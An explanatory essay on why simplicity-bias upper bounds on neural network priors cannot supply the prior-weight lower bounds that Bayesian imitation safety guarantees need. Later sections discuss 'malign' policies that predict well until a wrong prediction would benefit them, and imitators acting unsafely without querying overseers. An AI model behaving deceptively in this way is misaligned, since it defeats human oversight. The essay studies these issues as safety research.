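# Why an upper bound on a function's prior weight cannot secure a Bayesian dominance guarantee

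## Random networks, prior weights and simple functions

In Bayesian statistics, the prior weight of a hypothesis is the probability a learner gives it before seeing any data. Evidence multiplies that probability up or down, so a hypothesis with a tiny prior weight needs a lot of evidence to become plausible, and one that starts at zero stays there. Neural networks have implicit prior weights too. When a network's parameters are set at random, before any training, some input-output functions come up far more often than others. Researchers studying "simplicity bias" have found that the frequent functions are simple, meaning they have short descriptions.

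The finding that random networks mostly compute simple functions does not establish that a simple rule has enough prior weight for Bayesian theorems about imitation to apply. Those theorems show that a learner will come to behave much like the person or system it copies, provided that the true rule behind the copied behaviour had a decent prior weight to begin with. The finding implies that functions with a decent prior weight are simple, but the theorems would need the converse, that a simple rule has a decent prior weight.

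### From network weights to functions

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. (Prior weights are different; they are probabilities.) Each setting θ of the weights makes the network compute one function, f_θ. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call the rule that takes θ to f_θ the "parameter-function map". Many settings give the same function, and any probability distribution over weights induces one over functions. The prior weight P(f) is the probability that weights drawn at random from the initial distribution make the network compute f. It is the share of weight space that produces f, measured by that distribution, which is why much of the literature speaks of a function's "volume".

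The working example is the set of Boolean functions of seven binary inputs. Each function assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the 2^7 = 128 possible rows of seven zeros and ones. Listing the outputs in the numerical order of the rows turns the function into a string of 128 bits, so there are 2^128 functions, about 3.4 × 10^38. A uniform prior would give each of them a weight of 2^(−128), roughly 3 × 10^(−39).

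*Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) describes how to estimate P(f) by sampling, for ordinary networks as well as quantum ones. The experimenter draws random weights, runs every input through the network, and records a 1 where the output reaches 0.5 and a 0 where it does not, then repeats the process and counts how often each function appears. Valle Pérez and colleagues took up to 10^10 draws from a network with two hidden layers of 40 units. Under a uniform prior, the chance of seeing even one function twice in that many draws would be negligible, but some functions recurred constantly. Ranked by frequency, the functions fitted a curve on which the function of rank r has probability 1/(r ln 2^128), or about 1/(89r). On that curve, the most common function appears about once in 89 draws, some 10^36 times as often as under a uniform prior.

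Extending the same curve down to the last of the 2^128 functions gives an estimated range of 39 orders of magnitude in P(f). Ten billion draws provide little information about probabilities far below one in ten billion, so most of that range depends on the assumption that the curve continues in the same way beyond the sample. Estimates at the bottom of the sample are also distorted, because a function that appears once in N draws gets an estimated probability of 1/N, however small its true probability. Valle Pérez and colleagues drop such points from their plots of probability against complexity.

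The choice of initial distribution made little difference in their network, which used ReLU units (these pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero). It matters more for tanh units, whose response is S-shaped. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) widened the spread of the random weights in a ten-layer tanh network from 1 to 8, which weakened the bias towards simple functions. Even at a spread of 8, they estimate that the simplest functions have about 10^25 times the average probability.

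In practice, networks are usually trained by gradient descent, not by drawing random weights until a function fits the data. Mingard and colleagues rely on an earlier comparison in which gradient descent reached functions with roughly the probabilities that Bayesian updating from P(f) would give. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) examines as a separate question whether the initial bias is still visible after training. A Bayesian guarantee concerns the prior itself, so the problem about prior weights arises even if training follows Bayes' rule perfectly.

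### What counts as simple

The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints f's string on a fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. The function that always outputs 0 has a very short program, and so does the one that copies its last input bit, whose string is 0101…01. A string produced by 128 coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than one that contains the whole string. This is because fewer than 2^k programs are shorter than k bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 2^128 functions has a program more than ten bits shorter than its string.

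K depends on which universal machine is fixed. Any universal machine can run a translator for programs written for another, so by the invariance theorem, changing machines changes K by at most a constant that is the same for every string. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, warns that this constant "is not innocuous". For two fixed machines, the complexities per bit converge as the string grows. But for any particular string, a suitable choice of machines can make the difference as large as one likes. This is a real concern for strings of 128 bits, since someone could build a machine with a one-bit command for printing a string of their choice. Calling a particular seven-input function "simple" therefore presupposes a reasonably natural programming language.

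A more practical obstacle is that no algorithm computes K for every string, so experimenters use an estimate, written K̃(f). Valle Pérez and colleagues mostly use one based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which cuts a string into words and builds a dictionary of them as it goes. A repetitive string produces few words. They count the words with the string read forwards and then backwards, average the two counts, and multiply by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. For the all-zeros and all-ones strings, they use the logarithm alone, which is 7 for 128 bits.

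Compressors like Lempel-Ziv can miss regularities. A short program can generate the digits of π, but Lempel-Ziv finds hardly any repetition in them and rates them as complex. Other estimates, such as the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function, correlate with Lempel-Ziv but do not match it. Entropy is cruder still, because here it measures only how evenly the string divides into zeros and ones. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) gives the string 0101… as an example of a very simple function with maximum entropy.

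Valle Pérez and colleagues are somewhat reassured that several complexity estimates produce the same broad pattern, with the frequent functions scoring low on each. Sterkenburg is not persuaded by the step from this pattern to Kolmogorov complexity. He points out that every computable predictor favours strings that are short under some description scheme, so a network prior that resembles one popular compression algorithm is evidence only about that kind of simplicity. He doubts that it is even meaningful to treat that kind as a stand-in for a universal one. The agreement between estimates does show that the pattern isn't an accident of Lempel-Ziv, but the available estimates may all assign high complexity to functions like the digits of π, which have short programs.

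### Imitating a demonstrator

A policy gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. The demonstrator policy, π^d, is the policy that the person or system being imitated follows, and it may be random. Imitating the demonstrator means choosing actions with the same probabilities, so that events unfold much as they would if the demonstrator were acting.

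Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a travel agent who has three clients. Whenever a client wants a restaurant, the agent sends colleagues four yes-or-no answers about its features, such as whether it should have vegetarian options or a Michelin star. She goes by feel, and her answers vary from night to night. Each candidate policy sets the probability that she answers yes to 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each client and feature. Three clients and four features give twelve probabilities, so there are 3^12 = 531,441 candidates, including π^d.

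A Bayesian learner does not bet on a single candidate. It gives every policy π a prior weight w(π) greater than zero, with the weights adding up to 1, and predicts with the weighted average of all of them. That average is a Bayesian mixture. After each action by the demonstrator, the learner multiplies every policy's weight by the probability which that policy gave to the action, and rescales the results to add up to 1 again. Suppose the agent asks for a Michelin star. The policies that put the chance at 2/3 double their weight relative to those that put it at 1/3. If on another night she leaves the star out for the same client, every policy that had put the chance at 1 falls to zero and never recovers. (The imitator that Cohen and colleagues propose acts on a more cautious rule than the plain average, but it works from these same weights.)

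The list of candidates can be countably infinite. One example is the set of all programs that compute a policy, with prior weight proportional to 2^(−program length). This prior gives a simple demonstrator a large weight by construction. Whatever the prior, the guarantee requires the demonstrator policy to be on the list, an assumption known as realizability. The policy's weight w(π^d) must also not be too small, because the guarantee relies on dominance, which means that the mixture gives every event at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the true policy gives it.

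Cohen and colleagues note that the programmers will probably not know π^d, or they would have no need to imitate it, and so will have to estimate w(π^d). With the program-length prior, this means guessing the length of a program that would reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. If the prior instead comes from a neural network with random weights that computes action probabilities from the history, the programmers need some assurance that random weights produce the demonstrator's policy with at least a certain probability. An upper bound cannot provide this, because the true probability could be far below it.

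### Two claims about weight and simplicity

The whole subject turns on keeping two statements apart:

- (A) Every function with large prior weight is simple.
- (B) Every simple function has large prior weight.

Claim A means that complex functions have small weight. It is an upper bound, usually written P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f)−b), where a and b depend on the map but not on f. Claim B is a lower bound, for instance P(f) ≥ 2^(−βK(f)−c) with constants β and c, so "large" means large for a function of that complexity. With β = 1 and c = 0, claim B would give any function with a 20-bit program a probability of at least 2^(−20), about one in a million. An experimenter could then expect to see the function at least about 95 times in 10^8 draws, whereas claim A is consistent with its never appearing.

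Neither claim implies the other. Suppose a network computes the constant function 0 at every setting of its weights. Claim A is true of it, since the only function with any prior weight is a simple one, but claim B is false for every other simple function. B can also hold without A. If we start with a prior for which B holds, we can halve every function's prior weight and give the other half of the total probability to a single function whose string looks random. Each simple function's weight falls by at most a factor of two, which adds 1 to the constant c, so B still holds. A fails because a complex function now has at least half of the total probability.

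The theorems known for broad classes of maps establish A. They require the map itself to have a short description and depend on little else about the network. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that these arguments do not prove that a map is biased, only that any bias will follow the bound.

Experiments show that some simple functions have enormous weight, but not that every simple function does. Mingard and colleagues also measured the total probability of all functions at each level of complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, and in the network with the narrow spread of weights the probability of each falls roughly as 2^(−K), so the totals were nearly the same at every level. In the network with the wide spread, complex functions had most of the probability, and after training that network made markedly more errors on simple targets. The bias against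 complex functions therefore helps learning. But the total for a level doesn't show how probability is distributed among the functions at that level. A few common functions could have nearly all of it, while others that are just as simple have almost none.

This way of distinguishing A from B comes from interstice, a pseudonymous commenter on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where much informal work on AI safety appears. Commenting on the papers by Mingard and his co-authors, interstice argued that a prior deserves the name "simplicity prior" only if both claims hold. On this account, the mathematical results prove A, which is much the easier direction, and would hold even for a network that could learn only linear functions. interstice accepts that the experiments show some simple functions have large volumes, but points out that this is compatible with a very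 limited range of learnable functions.

Joar Skalse, a co-author of the comparison between gradient descent and random sampling, made the optimistic case in a related thread, posting as logical lunatic. He cited strong empirical evidence that simple functions have exponentially bigger volumes, but conceded that no rigorous proof explained why. His intuition was that if a function has a large volume, many of the parameters are redundant, so its description should compress. That is a good reason to believe A. B requires the reverse claim, that a function with a tiny volume must be complex, and this doesn't follow. A function may need thousands of network weights to be set very exactly and still have a three-line program in an ordinary programming language.

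It is easy to slip from one claim to the other in passing. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) argues that it can take few random draws to find a network that fits a training set when the target is simple, because simple target functions "have comparatively large prior mass". This may well be true of many simple functions, but as a premise about whichever simple function happens to be the target, it is claim B.

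Sterkenburg, writing about universal prediction rather than this exchange, gives an independent reason to think that B is the half that matters for guarantees. He argues that Solomonoff's method, an idealised Bayesian mixture over all effectively describable hypotheses, is provably reliable because it dominates every hypothesis in the class, and he finds it unclear what the preference for simplicity adds.

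## What a Bayesian imitation guarantee requires of the prior

Dominance follows directly from the definition of a Bayesian mixture. Write μ(x) for the probability that the true policy gives to a sequence of actions x, and ξ(x) for the probability that the mixture gives to it. Since ξ(x) is a weighted sum over the candidate policies, one of its terms is w(μ)·μ(x). No other term can be negative, so

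ξ(x) ≥ w(μ)·μ(x).

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) calls dominance the mixture's most important property. It holds for sequences of any length, however the actions depend on each other. If the true policy has a prior weight of 2^(−20), the mixture gives every sequence at least about a millionth of its probability under the true policy.

### From dominance to regret

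At each step, the learner's log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action that occurred. The product of these probabilities is ξ(x), the probability of the whole sequence x, so the losses add up to −ln ξ(x). *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) interprets this sum as the area under a training curve, so a model that gives the data a high probability overall learns to predict it quickly.

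A predictor that knew the true policy would have a total loss of −ln μ(x). The learner's regret is its own total loss, −ln ξ(x), minus that amount, which equals ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)). By dominance, this is at most ln(1/w(μ)). Since the bound holds for every sequence, it also holds for the total expected regret, which is the average regret over sequences that the true policy generates.

The bound is the same for any number of steps, so the average regret per step must shrink towards zero. With a weight of 2^(−20), for example, the total regret is at most 20 bits (13.9 in natural logarithms). Hutter derives from the bound that the mixture's probabilities converge to the true ones and that decisions based on them are nearly as good as decisions based on the truth. If each decision can lose at most one point and someone who knew μ would lose nothing, someone relying on the mixture would expect to lose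 at most 2 ln(1/w(μ)) points in total, or about 28 points at a weight of 2^(−20).

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that the bound is zero for a learner who starts out certain of the truth, grows as the prior belief in it shrinks, and is finite as long as that belief isn't zero. A finite bound may be enough for a theorem about the infinite future, but judging how the learner will do over the next thousand steps requires knowing how small the prior weight is.

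### The exact cost of learning a function

For a random demonstrator, the regret can be well below ln(1/w(μ)), because other policies may predict the same actions and their terms also add to ξ(x). For a deterministic function on a finite domain, we can replace the bound with an equation.

Take the functions of seven binary inputs again, with the prior P that a randomly initialised network gives them, and let f be the target. The learner meets the 128 inputs one at a time, in any order, and predicts each output before seeing it. At the start, the functions still in play have a total prior weight of 1. Each answer eliminates the functions that disagree with it. The probability that the learner gave to the correct answer is the total weight left after the elimination, divided by the total before it. When we multiply the 128 fractions together, every intermediate total cancels. What remains is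 the final total divided by 1, and the final total is P(f), because f is the only function that agrees with all 128 answers. Therefore

total log loss = log2(1/P(f)) bits.

Under a uniform prior, this total is 128 bits, one for each input, so the learner still gives each output a probability of 1/2 at the last input. For the most common function in the network that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled, which has a probability of about 1/89, the total is 6.5 bits over all 128 inputs. The total also limits the number of mistakes. If the learner always guesses the output it considers more probable, a wrong guess means that it gave the right answer a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit to the total. It can therefore make at most six mistakes on that common function. For a function with a prior weight below 2^(−128), the learner's total is higher than it would be if it gave each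 output a probability of 1/2 at every input.

If we know only that P(f) is at least 2^(−20), the learner loses at most 20 bits and makes at most 20 mistakes. Knowing only an upper bound of 2^(−20) tells us instead that it loses at least 20 bits. The loss could be 200 bits, or infinite if no setting of the weights produces f. The simplicity-bias bound is also an upper bound on P(f), so it implies a loss of at least aK̃(f) + b bits.

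### An imitator that asks for help

An imitator can have low regret and still be unsafe. Dominance prevents the mixture from giving too little probability to what the demonstrator does, but the mixture may still give some probability to things she would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) expresses this through the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and depends on their order. Suppose the demonstrator never takes a certain action and the mixture gives it a probability of 1%. The expected regret at that step is only about 0.01. But an imitator that samples its actions from the mixture will take that action about once in a hundred times, and the KL divergence from the mixture to the demonstrator is infinite. One such action may also lead to situations that the demonstrator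 would never have reached.

Cohen and colleagues' algorithm in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* addresses this by underestimating the probability of every action and asking the demonstrator with whatever probability is left over. It ranks the candidate policies by posterior weight, which is the prior weight updated on the demonstrator's choices. A policy belongs to the "top set" if its posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every policy ranked above it. The programmers choose α, a number between 0 and 1.

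For example, suppose four policies have posterior weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. With α = 0.1, the top set contains only the first two, because the third policy's share of the first three policies' combined weight is 0.08/0.98, or about 0.082, which is less than α. With α = 0.01, the top set contains all four. A smaller α makes the imitator consider more policies, up to a maximum of 1/α.

For each possible action, the imitator then uses the lowest probability that any policy in the top set assigns to it. If the policies disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to query the demonstrator, who then picks the action. In the travel-agent example, one policy in the top set might assign probability 1/3 to requesting a Michelin star and another 2/3. The imitator requests the star with probability 1/3, leaves it out with probability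 1/3, and asks the agent with probability 1/3. As long as π^d is in the top set, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action without a query than the demonstrator would be to choose it.

Cohen and colleagues simulated this example with α = 10^(−14). A simulated client quits once the recommendations fit some other set of tastes more than 100 times better than the client's own. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator made 487 queries on average, and no client quit. Only about three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so the agent handled roughly 4% of the recommendations herself. The one run they describe in detail shows the imitator's caution. After 1,000 steps, it gave one combination of answers a probability of 0.11 instead of the true 0.22, because of a rival policy with about a four-millionth of the true policy's posterior weight.

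The simulation could track all 531,441 candidates, but this is infeasible for anything like a language model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues describe finding a tractable approximation as an open problem. They suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step towards one, but are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant alternatives.

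### Where the demonstrator's weight enters

The prior weight w(π^d) appears in all five of the paper's main theorems. Theorem 2 has the simplest dependence on it:

the probability that π^d stays in the top set forever is at least 1 − α/w(π^d).

The proof tracks the inverse of the demonstrator policy's posterior weight, which starts at 1/w(π^d). Each time the demonstrator acts, the inverse does not increase on average over her possible actions. A non-negative quantity with this property has at most a 1-in-M chance of ever reaching M times its starting value. For the posterior weight to fall to α, the inverse must reach 1/α, which is w(π^d)/α times its starting value, so this has probability at most α/w(π^d). A policy whose posterior weight stays above α is always in the top set, since the combined weight in the definition can't exceed 1.

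Theorem 1 limits the querying. Let θ be the probability of a query at a given step and |A| the number of available actions. If we cube θ at every step and add up the cubes over all time, the expected total is at most

|A|·α^(−3)·(24/w(π^d) + 12).

Because this bound is finite, the query probability must tend to zero, although the number of queries may be infinite. By Theorem 3, if π^d stays in the top set, the cubes of the difference between the imitator's and the demonstrator's action probabilities have nearly the same bound as the queries, divided by 1 − α/w(π^d).

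The last two theorems compare whole histories, assuming that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. Theorem 4 bounds the KL divergence from the imitator to the demonstrator over t steps by a quantity that grows as t^(2/3), so the average per step goes to zero. The coefficient of t^(2/3) increases with both 1/α and 1/w(π^d). Theorem 5 is the safety result. If an event would have been sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, then it is also unlikely that the event happens under the imitator while π^d is in the top set. How unlikely it must be under the demonstrator depends on t and on the bound from Theorem 1, and so again on the prior weight.

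These bounds are very loose. With a uniform prior over the travel agent's 531,441 candidate policies and her 17 possible actions, the bound in Theorem 1 is about 2 × 10^50. The total it bounds can't exceed 32,768 in a run of 32,768 steps, because no probability is greater than 1. Theorem 5 is also loose in this example. An inequality in its proof shows that, even over a single step, its bound is below 1 only for events to which the demonstrator gives a probability below about e^(−6×10^16). The theorems establish that querying declines toward zero and that safety carries over in the limit, but the only evidence that either happens in a reasonable time is a simulation of a small, favorable problem.

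Cohen and colleagues' theorems assume realizability, which they concede is infeasible in many contexts because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. They think it plausible that the imitator would still avoid a bad event if the best approximation on the list avoided it, but they leave that question to later work. The theorems also require a good choice of α, which should be "a few orders of magnitude" below w(π^d). Cohen and colleagues offer no general guidance on estimating w(π^d), since it depends entirely on the prior.

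### Mistaking an upper bound for an estimate

Suppose the prior comes from a randomly initialised network, and the programmers have calculated from the simplicity-bias bound that the demonstrator's policy, π^d, has a prior weight of at most 2^(−20). They treat this upper bound as an estimate of the weight. They want the chance of losing π^d from the top set to be at most 1/128, so they set α to 2^(−20)/128 = 2^(−27). The table shows what the theorems imply if the weight is 2^(−20), and if it is 2^(−40), which the upper bound also allows.

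| True weight w(π^d) | α | Bound on the chance of losing π^d (Theorem 2) | Query bound, relative to the first row (Theorem 1) | Regret bound for the plain mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−20) | 2^(−27) | 1/128 | 1 | 20 bits |
| 2^(−40) | 2^(−27) | 8192 | about 2^20 | 40 bits |
| 2^(−40) | 2^(−47) | 1/128 | about 2^80 | 40 bits |

In the second row, Theorem 2 gives only an upper bound of 8192 on a probability, which every probability satisfies. Theorems 3 and 4 don't apply, because they require α to be smaller than w(π^d).

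The imitator itself may also go wrong from the first step. A policy with a weight of 2^(−40) starts in the top set only if it and all the policies ranked above it have a combined weight of at most 2^(−13) (1/8192). In the seven-input network, the most common function alone has far more weight than that. If the prior over policies is even roughly as uneven, π^d starts outside the top set. It may enter later, if the demonstrator's choices raise its posterior weight enough. Until then, the imitator relies entirely on policies that are all wrong. It asks for help when they disagree, but if they all agree on something the demonstrator would never do, it does that without asking, and the programmers see the low query rate they were hoping for.

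Lowering α to 2^(−47) restores the guarantee but increases the query bound, as shown in the last row. The factor α^(−3) makes the bound 2^60 times larger, and the smaller prior weight contributes another factor of 2^20, for a combined increase of about 10^24 times. Cohen and colleagues describe the bound as "effectively quartic" in 1/w(π^d) when α is set properly, and call this a weakness of their approach.

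If α is too small, the demonstrator may have to answer more questions than necessary, but Theorem 2 still holds, whereas the guarantee is lost if α is too large. The programmers therefore need only a lower bound on the weight for safety. If they know that w(π^d) is at least L and will accept a failure probability of δ, they can use any α below δL. If they know only an upper bound U, they can rule out values of α above δU as too large for the theorem to guarantee δ, but they can't determine how much smaller α must be.

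The same condition recurs in later work. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator to restrain a reward-seeking agent, and restate Theorem 2 with the condition α < δ·w(μ). *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) instead bounds the probability that a proposed action causes harm. It keeps a similar set of leading theories, and the true theory is guaranteed to remain in the set with probability 1 − δ only if α is below δ times that theory's prior probability.

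### Why caution costs more than prediction

In the last column of the table, reducing the weight from 2^(−20) to 2^(−40) only doubles the regret bound. The bound for plain Bayesian prediction grows logarithmically with the inverse of the prior weight because the learner weighs all the candidates together. If it gives most of its weight to a wrong answer, the policies responsible all lose that weight at once. Cohen and colleagues compare their imitator to a predictor that always follows the single policy with the highest posterior weight. If N wrong policies rank above the true one, and each makes its first error only once it ranks highest, this predictor makes N errors before it follows the true policy. Its error bound is proportional to 1/w(π^d).

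Some of these extra queries seem unavoidable. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a hard case in reply to *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the Alignment Forum post in which Cohen presented the result (michaelcohen, 2021). There are N equally weighted policies, one of them true, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On every decision, exactly one policy dissents from all the others. The dissenter is usually wrong, but on one decision it is the true policy, and all the others recommend the same catastrophic action. Nobody can tell in advance which decision that is, so the imitator has to query on all N of them, which is 1/w(π^d) queries. Christiano guessed that the correct model of a human demonstrator has a prior weight below 2^(−10^14). A logarithmic bound would then be about 10^14 bits, which is large, but a linear bound would be more than 2^(10^14)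 queries, which is hopeless.

Cohen agreed that the number of queries can be no better than this in the worst case, and added that the bound he had proved was worse. But he found the worst case preposterous as a picture of the real world. He argued that if the learner first observes a paragraph of text, surely at least half of the policies that outweigh the true one would have predicted a different paragraph. As long as each observation rules out at least half of the Policies that remain, the number of queries is logarithmic. The paper similarly suggests letting the demonstrator choose the first N actions and treating the resulting posterior weights as the new prior. If half of the remaining weight is on wrong predictions at every step, a policy that starts at 2^(−40) needs only about 40 steps to have the most weight. Christiano replied that the safety argument would then rest on this early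 phase, which the theorem does not cover, and that someone should formalise it.

The guarantee still needs a lower bound on the prior weight even if the early phase goes well. For a deterministic demonstrator, the posterior weight of π^d after N actions is its prior weight w(π^d) divided by the probability that the mixture gave to those actions. The learner's predictions determine that probability, but w(π^d) remains unknown.

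Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, sketched a way to avoid most of the linear query count for deterministic policies with two possible actions. She assumed that the true policy's prior weight is at least some known δ, and discarded every policy below that. She also assumed that the "malign" policies, which predict well until a wrong prediction would be useful to them, have a combined weight of at most ε. Her imitator takes an action without querying if the policies in favour of it outweigh the rest by more than ε, or if no remaining policy favours the alternative. Otherwise it queries. While the remaining weight is much larger than ε, a query happens only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer eliminates about half of the weight, and roughly log(1/ε) queries are enough. After that, each query eliminates at least one policy of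 weight at least δ from a remaining total of about ε, which adds at most about ε/δ queries.

Christiano accepted that this settled the number of queries for deterministic demonstrators, but he gave a significant probability to ε/δ being 2^100 or more. Cohen expected a much smaller ratio, arguing that a malign policy has to work out the right answer before it can depart from it, and so should need a longer program than an honest one. Christiano replied that a part of a program can be more complex than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it. They disagreed about the ratio of two prior weights, and an upper bound on each weight would not help resolve that disagreement. Kosoy commented that determining δ and ε "is not easy".

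## What the coding theorem proves for a network, and which half is lost

Both claims about weight and simplicity do hold for one prior. Take a universal machine and toss a coin each time it needs the next bit of its program. Let P_U(x) be the probability that the machine prints the string x and halts. The coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in 1974, states that

2^(−K(x)) ≤ P_U(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+c)

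for some constant c that is the same for every x. The inequality on the right is claim A, and the one on the left is claim B. The theoretical case for simplicity bias in neural networks adapts this theorem, but only the inequality on the right carries over to a network.

The machine must be able to tell where its program ends, so no program may be the beginning of another. Vitányi (2012), in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability*, explains that on an ordinary universal machine, the sum of 2^(−length) over all halting programs is infinite, so the terms can't be probabilities. With the restriction, the sum is at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). The restriction makes programs slightly longer, because a program that contains a string of N bits must also specify where the string stops. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, bounds the total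 length by N + 2 log2 N bits plus a constant, which for a function of seven inputs (N = 128) is 142 bits plus the constant.

### The lower bound needs a universal machine

The inequality on the left has a short proof. By definition, x has a program that is K(x) bits long. The coin tosses produce those bits with probability 2^(−K(x)), and the machine then prints x and halts. Any other programs that print x can only add to this probability, so P_U(x) ≥ 2^(−K(x)).

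This proof works for any machine, universal or not, as long as we measure complexity by the machine's own programs. For a machine T, let K_T(x) be the length of its shortest program for x, or infinity if it has none. The same coin-tossing argument gives P_T(x) ≥ 2^(−K_T(x)). But we want a bound in terms of K(x), the length of the shortest program for x in a general-purpose language. For that, K_T(x) must not be much larger than K(x).

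The invariance theorem gives only the opposite inequality, K(x) ≤ K_T(x) + c_T. T could run the universal machine's programs in the same way only if T were universal too.

A neural network can be treated as a machine whose program is its list of weights. The seven-input network that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled has about 2,000 weights. If a computer stores each weight as a 32-bit number, every program for this network is about 64,000 bits long. If all settings of the weights are equally likely, the coin-tossing argument shows that any function the network can compute has a probability of at least 2^(−64,000). This lower bound is valid but useless, because it allows a loss of 64,000 bits on a function for which guessing every output would lose only 128. The bound also doesn't apply to functions that no setting of the weights computes.

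A short program may also depend on operations that the network lacks. Suppose a program treats the seven input bits as a number, applies an arithmetic rule to it a thousand times, and outputs the last digit of the result. Writing "repeat 1,000 times" takes a few characters. A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed series of layers and has no instruction for repeating a step, so to compute the function the same way, it needs suitable weights for every repetition. If 500 independent weights must each fall in a range that random initialisation hits half the time, this way of computing the function contributes only 2^(−500) to its probability. Other weight settings may compute the same function differently, for example by storing its table of outputs. Their probabilities add to the total, but the coding theorem does not guarantee that the total is large.

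Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, explain the missing lower bound in much the same way. They note that computable maps, meaning input-output rules that finish on every input, have less computing power than a universal machine, so a map may be unable to produce some simple outputs, or may produce them only from long inputs. They regard the upper bound as more fundamental than the lower bound. If a simple map often produced a complex output, it would be as if the map had created information, whereas a simple output with a tiny probability violates no principle of information theory.

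### The upper bound survives

The upper bound for a network follows from a method of describing functions. Let n be the number of binary inputs, so each function is a string x of 2^n bits. Let "the map" be a rule that fixes the network's architecture and initial weight distribution for every n. Assume for now that the weights take only finitely many values.

Given the map and n, a program can build the complete table of P(x) by going through every setting of the weights, running the network on all 2^n inputs each time, and adding up the probability of each function. This would take an extremely long time, but Kolmogorov complexity measures only a program's length.

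Next, the program lays the functions end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, giving each a segment as long as its probability. A string of k bits picks out a piece of the interval that is 2^(−k) long: the first bit selects the left or right half, the second bit selects half of that, and so on. Every segment contains a piece at least a quarter as long as itself. The program finds the largest piece in each segment and uses its bits as the function's codeword. This piece is at least P(x)/4 long, so the codeword has at most log2(1/P(x)) + 2 bits. The pieces don't overlap, so no codeword is the beginning of another.

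To recover a function from its codeword, a decoder rebuilds the table and finds the segment that contains the piece. The same decoder works for every function and every n, so its length is a constant. Therefore

K(x | map, n) ≤ log2(1/P(x)) + c,

where the left-hand side is the length of the shortest program for x when the map and n are already available. Rearranged, this gives P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x | map, n)+c).

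For example, the most common function in the seven-input network has a probability of about 1/89. Its codeword has at most 8 bits, compared with 128 for its full table of outputs. At most about 89 functions can be that common, so a few bits are enough to identify one of them. A rare function needs a long codeword, but the inequality allows it to have a much shorter description of some other kind.

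Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derive the bound this way for computable maps in general, using a Shannon-Fano-Elias code built from segments like those above. They give the codeword length as log2(1/P(x)) + 1, without rounding up to a whole number of bits. Gács's version has + 2, and the difference is absorbed into the additive constant.

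For a universal machine the upper bound is harder to prove, because nobody can compute the table. Some programs never halt, and there is no general way to tell which. Vitányi's proof runs all programs in parallel and increases its estimate of P_U(x) whenever a program for x halts. Each time the estimate reaches a new power of two, x receives a new segment half as long as that power. The segments for x have a total length of at most P_U(x), so the segments for all strings fit between 0 and 1, and the longest segment for x gives a codeword only three bits longer than log2(1/P_U(x)). So if many long programs together give a string a high probability, it must also have a short program, as Gács points out.

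### What the bound requires

The proof yields K(x | map, n), which depends on the map. To replace it with plain K(x), we have to pay for a description of the map and of n:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+K(map)+K(n)+c).

Gács states the textbook form of this result for any computable probability distribution μ: K(x) ≤ log2(1/μ(x)) + K(μ) + c. If μ is the network's prior P, a description of the map and n is also a description of μ, and the two bounds agree. The textbook form doesn't require every setting of the weights to be equally likely, so it covers the bell-shaped distributions usually used to initialize networks. It also doesn't require the weights to be discrete, as long as some program can calculate P(x) to any desired accuracy. Such a program always exists when the weights are discrete, as they are in any network running on a digital computer.

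Dingle and colleagues list five conditions for seeing simplicity bias in practice. The map must be simple, meaning that K(map) + K(n) is small compared with the complexity of a typical output. There must be many outputs, and many more inputs than outputs. The map must be nonlinear, and it must not produce many pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π.

Of these conditions, only the simplicity of the map is needed to turn the theorem into a useful statement about K(x). The conditions on the number of inputs and outputs and on nonlinearity make it possible for some outputs to be far more common than others. Without them the upper bound still holds, but the outputs may show no such bias. The condition on pseudorandom outputs is included because experimenters have to estimate complexity.

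A complex map can be heavily biased towards some outputs without favouring simple ones. Dingle and colleagues filled a 32 × 32 matrix with random entries of 1 and −1, multiplied it by binary input vectors, and set each entry of the result to 0 if it was negative and 1 otherwise. More than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but an output's probability was unrelated to its complexity. Describing that matrix takes about 1,024 bits, far more than the 32 bits of any output. The team also built matrices from a single row, shifting it by one place to make each new row. Simplicity bias appeared only when the first row was itself very simple.

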